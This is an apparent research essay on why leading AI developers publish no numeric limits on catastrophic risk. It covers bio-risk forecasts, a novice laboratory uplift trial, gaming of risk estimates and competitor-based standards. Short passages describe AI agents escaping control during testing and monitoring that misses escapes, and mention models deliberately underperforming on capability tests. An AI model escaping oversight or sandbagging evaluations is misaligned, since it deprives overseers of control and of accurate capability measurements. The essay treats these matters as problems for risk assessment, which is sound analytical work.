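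The hardest input to estimate is the number of people who would try. He illustrated this with ricin, a poison that criminals have used more often than viruses. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists believed that more than 10 people a year intend to use it, over thirty times as many. Governments may have better information on this than academics.

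Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year without the AI help and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's figures. However, they had read a draft of his reasoning, so they may have anchored on his numbers. Individual reviewers disagreed much more, and some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. The typical range also widened as the calculation went on, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

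An estimate with such a wide range can still show that some limits would be exceeded. Righetti put the increase in annual risk at about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10. If a developer's limit were 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, even the bottom of the range would be ten times too high, so the developer would know that it needed safeguards despite the hundredfold uncertainty. If the limit were 1 in 100, it would fall within the range, and the estimate couldn't show whether safeguards were needed.

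Righetti valued the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year and concluded that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition is a threshold for how severe an outcome is, while his figure is an expected loss, which also depends on how likely the outcome is. In his model, an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, which would count as severe harm however unlikely it was. The right comparison for his $100 billion would be a maximum expected loss, which OpenAI's framework doesn't have.

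### What biologists and forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey from 2025. In that survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

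The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But only governments can impose the screening requirement, so a developer with a limit on its own model's risk couldn't rely on the full reduction.

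Most of the survey's participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had risen to 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, even though the event was slightly broader (100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). The two samples were different, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other. The gap is still a reason to be careful with capability thresholds that rest on what experts say they would believe after a hypothetical test result.

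In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, at least a quarter of them would have put the risk below it and at least half above it. These estimates also include accidents such as laboratory leaks, so a developer would still need to work out how much of the risk came from its model.

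### A laboratory trial tests the experts

Researchers can check some of the inputs to an estimated 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic, although a few years of observation are not enough to check the estimate itself. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

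| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that one trial can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than expertise.

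The trial's results are uncertain because few novices succeeded. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. That range excludes the forecasters' 27% but not a modest benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. The forecasters expected the rate to rise only slightly, to 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but many of them, or their field, had already underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests.

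Forecasters changed their estimates of the probability of an epidemic only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Learning of a fivefold error in one input may have had such a small effect because the forecasts also covered accidents and attacks by skilled people, who don't need an AI model to teach them laboratory work.

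The range of answers narrowed considerably in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the results and each other's forecasts. Some of this may be forecasters moving towards the group. Still, a measured success rate is a better input than a guess, and a developer could repeat the trial with each major model. The forecasters thought the trial was relevant to the wider risk. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic would rise to 0.7%.

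According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an earlier post about SaferAI's work, early estimates of nuclear reactor risk were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better ones. AI risk estimates could realistically improve in the same way for inputs that somebody can measure, such as laboratory success, but that is less likely for the number of people who want to start an epidemic.

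### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher probabilities. The study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For several risks, they thought the chance would still be at least 10% after practical countermeasures.

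A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 2% a year, roughly seven times the 0.3% baseline for an epidemic in the biology surveys. Some of this difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, because $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The 18 probabilities are also hard to combine. If they were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But categories such as "dangerous AI capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" overlap, so one event could count under both. The study is therefore better suited to its stated purpose, deciding which risks deserve attention first, than to estimating total risk. It also doesn't estimate how much risk any particular model adds, which a developer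 would need to know before a release.

### Loss of control

The cyber and biological models start from past events. Criminals attack companies every day, and natural epidemics give some idea of how many people an engineered epidemic might kill. No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to adjust. Multiplying a baseline rate by the effect of AI doesn't work either, because the rate without AI is zero.

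*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that work on catastrophic AI risk usually handles uncertainty through narratives or sets of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which makes it hard to use for setting risk thresholds. One alternative is to ask experts for numbers, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that researchers have barely explored how well expert elicitation works for frontier AI, particularly for rare and severe events with little or no data. The biologists in the Active Site survey were predicting tasks that they do themselves, whereas nobody has comparable experience of losing control of a highly capable AI system.

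Some researchers assume figures for catastrophic AI risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) takes its starting figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. In the example, 18 months of very rapid progress at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

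The paper also tests a lower starting point of 25%, keeping the cap's proportional effect on cumulative hazard the same. Cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − *P*) for a probability *P*. Going from 75% to 40% reduces it from 1.39 to 0.51, a cut of 63%, and the same cut takes 25% down to 10%. The paper states that the 75% and 40% are judgements in a worked example and that it doesn't estimate the risk of catastrophe. These figures can help compare policies under stated assumptions, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether a company had exceeded a limit.

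*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a billion chance would be equally unacceptable under a limit on expected loss. A developer could avoid this problem by limiting the probability alone, but would still have to estimate it.

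Developers have data on the early steps, such as OpenAI's reported count of more than 80 losses of control during testing. With full records, a developer could calculate how often agents escape, how often monitoring misses an escape, and how long missed escapes go undetected. No such records exist for the later steps, in which an escaped system gains enough resources to resist shutdown and people fail to stop it.

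A limit such as no more than one undetected escape per 100,000 test runs would therefore be possible now for the early steps. American nuclear regulators use their core-damage benchmark in a similar way, but nuclear engineers also have models of what happens after core damage.

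## Why the number is missing: infeasible, unwise or avoided

Researchers have published rough estimates of some catastrophic AI risks, but none of the leading developers has published a numeric likelihood limit to compare them with. Developers and researchers have offered three kinds of reason: the risk is too hard to estimate, a number would mislead people or invite manipulation, and society, rather than a company, should choose the number. Critics suspect that developers could give a number but prefer not to.

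### "Too hard to estimate"

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's account of why AI risk is harder to quantify than the risk of a reactor accident:

- Nuclear engineers often work from records of how frequently components have failed, while AI developers have little evidence of this kind and rely more on experts' judgement.
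- A nuclear plant has a clearly defined use, but people can use a frontier model for almost anything.
- Frontier AI frameworks deal more with deliberate misuse than aviation safety rules do.
- Developers have to prepare for future models as well as assess present ones.

Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. They add that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

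These difficulties explain why a company can't show that it is below a limit, but not why it doesn't state one. A limit is a choice about how much risk to accept, and a company can make that choice before it can measure the risk. American nuclear staff suggested a maximum frequency for serious accidents in 1973, two years before anyone had a method for calculating it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI accepts that the science is still developing but suggests that Google DeepMind state the risk tolerance it uses now, "as they nonetheless will operate with one".

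But a company that adopts a limit without estimating the risk doesn't know what it is promising. Suppose it chooses 1 in 100,000 a year. If all frontier models turn out to carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, the company has promised to stop releasing them. If the risk is 1 in 10 million, the limit has no effect. Nobody could enforce the limit in either case until somebody had estimated the risk. This is a strong argument against making a number binding today, but a weaker one against publishing a provisional number.

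The general-purpose nature of AI is less of an obstacle to numeric limits than it seems, because the Forum describes frameworks as covering a narrow set of extreme risks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators specify which harms a limit covers. Regulators might include only single events that cause large-scale harm, and only when no other company that built a product on the model could be held responsible instead.

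Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether to split it by type of harm. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits (3 × 30 = 90 in a million).

Scarce data probably don't fully explain why the limits are missing. Data are much scarcer for loss of control than for cyberattacks, so if data were the only obstacle, developers would probably have adopted numeric limits for cyberattacks first. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contain no numeric limit for either risk.

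*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also suggests that a lack of scientific consensus is only part of the problem. It distinguishes problems caused by that lack from conflicts with established risk management and from failures to apply methods that experts already agree on. It classifies the difficulty of tying acceptance criteria to actual harm as a conflict with established risk management, and the difficulty of tracking how risk accumulates across companies as a failure to apply agreed methods.

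### False precision and gaming

Suppose a company announces that its model has a 0.02% annual chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The figure is the median guess of a dozen specialists, whose answers ranged from 0.0005% to 1%, but readers may take it for a measurement. Managers may also stop looking for dangers that nobody has modelled once the estimated total risk is below the company's limit.

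When a likelihood is too uncertain to give as a single number, publishing a range would solve much of the problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that sound engineering requires people to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then update it. Where understanding is poor, they expect an honest assessment to show high uncertainty. A word such as "low" has no range attached, so it can hide more uncertainty than a number does.

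Gaming is a more serious objection. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that the subjective process makes this easy, with "an added veneer of plausibility". For example, a company might have a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and an honest estimate of 1 in 2,000, calculated by multiplying three inputs. If it halves each input, the estimate falls to 1 in 16,000 and the model passes. Experts often disagree by much more than a factor of two, so the company could defend each change.

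Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the calculation to different assessors, so that an assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total towards a desired answer. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance that attackers acquire the agent, another the chance that they produce enough of it, and another the chance that they release it. Regulators can also check a company's estimates, but this takes considerable expertise, and they may have to produce estimates of their own.

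Companies can game capability thresholds too. According to GovAI, one justification for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was that its old policy had created perverse incentives. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. The same problem arises whenever a company makes a judgement that could seriously harm its business, whether about a capability or a probability. Numeric limits are probably more vulnerable, because estimates of risk are less certain than test results, but outside verification would help with both.

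### "Society should decide"

A company that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision. Choosing an acceptable risk also means deciding how much to value human lives and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

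The industry says something similar. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that the final decision on acceptable risks and benefits "requires inclusive public discourse". Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the same argument about AI in high-risk uses such as emergency response and clinical triage. It argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can set the acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set one.

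Governments have set very different numeric limits for other dangers. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British authorities consider an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable if its likelihood exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but the size of the gap suggests that other industries offer no single standard for a developer to copy.

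Regulators could instead look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or weigh risks against benefits. Maritime regulators took the second approach by working out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenues to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

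All this is a good reason for a government to make the final choice. It doesn't explain why companies set limits in words, since a company that calls a risk "acceptable" has also made the choice on society's behalf. A developer could publish a provisional number and promise to replace it once a government sets one. That number might also help the government. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic recalled hoping that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws.

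For now, governments and AI companies are each leaving the other to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds, and the EU code and California's SB 53 also let developers set the acceptable level of risk. The companies' industry body says the public should decide.

### Using a number before anyone can rely on it

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, where they set capability thresholds. They designed this proposal for a period when risk estimates are poor. For example, a company could keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggested was too lax if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate.

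They also suggest a limited role for numbers in decisions about a particular model. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to carry out more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the estimate ranges from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. A strict rule would require the company to decide which part of the range to believe, but under the softer rule, the fact that part of the range is above the limit could be enough to send the decision to the board.

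The weakness of this approach is that managers can ignore a number that never determines a decision. Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds make companies more likely to act on their risk estimates, but this advantage shrinks if the threshold is only one consideration among many. They propose relying on the numbers more as the estimates improve.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a stricter possibility, in which regulators compare estimates with a tolerance set in advance before licensing a system. It also explains that safety in nuclear power and aviation starts with requirements to withstand specific scenarios, and that probability calculations supplement them. An AI developer could likewise add a numeric limit while keeping its capability tests and required safeguards.

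In 2024, Koessler and colleagues encouraged companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds immediately. More than two years later, the leading developers' frameworks still don't contain even a provisional number. Unreliable estimates can't fully explain this, because the proposal doesn't depend on reliable ones. Developers may have thought experimenting wasn't worth the effort, or may have tried it privately.

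### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman and colleagues make the strongest accusation of avoidance. They wrote their essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their main finding was that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. The companies have since replaced most of these versions, but the finding still applies to the new ones.

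Collman and colleagues mainly criticize developers for listing the dangers they can foresee and treating everything else as safe enough to leave out. For instance, Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive models in its March 2025 policy because it thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify omitting a capability, but that a lack of understanding doesn't.

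The risks that a framework leaves out can matter more than the ones it lists. If a company keeps each of three listed risks at 1 in 10,000 a year, but the unlisted risks add up to 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1.3 in 1,000, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the unlisted risks.

They also object that developers treat test results as the upper limit of a model's abilities. A test can only establish a lower limit, since the model may do better with other prompts or further training, or may underperform on purpose. They want developers to estimate the chance that their tests miss a dangerous capability and include it in the total risk.

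Unknown dangers are the hardest part to estimate, and here companies have their strongest case that they can't produce a number. But a company could start with its own record. If it later found a serious gap in two of its last ten risk assessments, it would have a rough basis for deciding how much to trust the next one.

Collman and colleagues argue that an honest assessment would expose the recklessness of building ever more capable models, discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist at all. They write that it is "not a coincidence" that developers don't quantify their uncertainty, but concede that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps. Their explanation is an inference from incentives. It depends partly on their belief that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds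 superintelligence, since a company that sincerely estimated its risk at one in a million would have much less to hide.

They don't insist that every number be public. A framework could describe how developers estimate likelihoods, and developers could share the results in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop dangerous work. This would address a company's worry about frightening the public, but the company might still worry that its work would be stopped.

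### Legal exposure and freedom to release

Under SB 53, California could more easily penalize a company for exceeding its own numeric limit than for breaking a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A company's lawyers would therefore have an obvious reason to prefer "acceptable", though it is an inference that they gave such advice. SB 53 can't be the original cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks without numeric limits in 2023, two years before California passed the law. The law may still discourage them from adding one now.

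The evidence that developers want to stay free to release models is more direct, although it concerns promises to pause, not numeric limits. It comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", which meant that a company that had declared a model unsafe without certain safeguards would have to hurry to build them.

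According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as necessary, but without that will, "overreaching" can do serious harm. On this account, Anthropic weakened its promise partly because keeping it would have put the company at too great a disadvantage while its rivals were free to continue. This is a form of unwillingness that Anthropic has stated openly.

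Critics in the same discussion were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another pointed to the fortunes that people connected with Anthropic stood to make when it went public. A financial interest gives someone a motive, but it doesn't show that the motive decided the matter.

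Karnofsky had also proposed "escape clauses" in earlier work, which would let a company stop following its commitments if a rival that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. A developer could attach the same kind of clause to a numeric limit, so competition is a reason to make the limit conditional rather than to omit it.

### Standards that depend on competitors

Many frameworks already refer to what rivals have done. The Frontier Model Forum described the approaches of six members as of June 2025:

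| Developer | How its framework took other models or tools into account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable protections |
| Google | Might make its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Anthropic | Compared risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
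| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | Looked for outcomes that weren't already possible with existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Looked for a material increase over public research and existing tools |

Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks. The Forum defends such comparisons by arguing that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also admits that the comparisons can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up.

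Comparing a new system's risk with that of existing systems can be a legitimate alternative to setting a numeric limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works when the existing level of risk is acceptable and reasonably stable. In AI, each release can change the level that the next one is compared with.

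Suppose a developer's safeguards keep its risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, and a rival releases a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the developer promises only to remain safer than its rival, it can let its own risk rise to 1 in 1,100, about nine times the original level. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

A developer could still use a number. When AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase, but they want it stated in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer could promise that a release will add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of a major attack. Clauses about competitors therefore help explain why companies resist a fixed ceiling on total risk, but not why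 they leave the permitted increase unquantified. One possible motive, also an inference, is to avoid revealing how far a company has loosened its standard to keep up with competitors.

### Probabilities that executives are said to accept

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts the missing limits with company leaders' statements about the danger. In Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, he asks for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He writes that they instead admit the risk could be "one in ten, one in five, even one in three". Euronews (2025) reported the statement on 3 December.

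This is a second-hand summary from a critic, and Russell doesn't attribute the figures to particular executives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that its expert panel, which includes Russell, shares significant concerns about advanced AI. Russell calls his limit "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", but it is 10,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage.

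Comparing the figures with an annual limit also requires knowing the time period they cover. If an executive meant a 10% chance over 20 years, the annual risk would be about 0.5%, still roughly 50 times the nuclear benchmark and 500,000 times Russell's limit.

If executives do hold such views, they can evidently put a rough number on the danger. But an estimate for the whole industry doesn't show how much risk one model adds or how much risk the speaker considers acceptable. It may also make a limit awkward to adopt, because a company whose chief executive had publicly put the danger at one in ten would have to explain why its own share was small enough to meet a limit of one in a million.

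Safeguard performance targets are a better test of whether developers are unable or unwilling to set numeric limits, because they don't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Meta and xAI have published such targets. Their frameworks include numbers for things they can measure but none for the probability of a catastrophe, as one would expect if inability were the main problem.

OpenAI's record fits that explanation less well. OpenAI measured how often Astra refused jailbreak requests but had not announced a minimum refusal rate beforehand. It may have worried that a target chosen for one model would be wrong for the next, or it may have wanted to remain free to decide later. Anthropic has also set no pass mark, but it has given a reason.

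### Evidence that would settle the question

Inability and unwillingness can look the same in a published framework, but they should leave different traces elsewhere:

| Where to look | What would suggest inability | What would suggest unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records of release decisions | Staff tried to estimate the risk, but the ranges were too wide to use | Staff proposed a workable limit and executives rejected it because it might delay a release |
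| Comments on draft laws and codes | The company asked for research or offered a provisional number | The company opposed even a non-binding number, citing liability or competition |
| Frameworks written after estimates improve | Limits appear first for cyberattacks and biological weapons | No limits appear, even where the estimates are good |
| Limits on early steps, such as undetected escapes per 100,000 test runs | The company adopts them while leaving the chance of catastrophe open | The company rejects these as well |

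A single company might sincerely doubt its estimates of how likely loss of control is and also be glad that the doubt gives it a reason not to commit to a numeric limit.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five frameworks with international risk management standards and found that companies rarely justify their choice of thresholds or connect them to likelihood. They recommend that future standards have developers explain why they use qualitative or quantitative criteria and how they deal with uncertainty. They also note that companies may already consider such uncertainties internally. Publishing this reasoning would give outsiders something more specific to check than a developer's motives.

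Some internal records may become public without the companies' cooperation. In California's suit against OpenAI, the state can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant documents. The case is about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safety assurances, so the documents may not deal with numeric limits. They could still show whether staff had estimated the risk and what executives did with the estimate.
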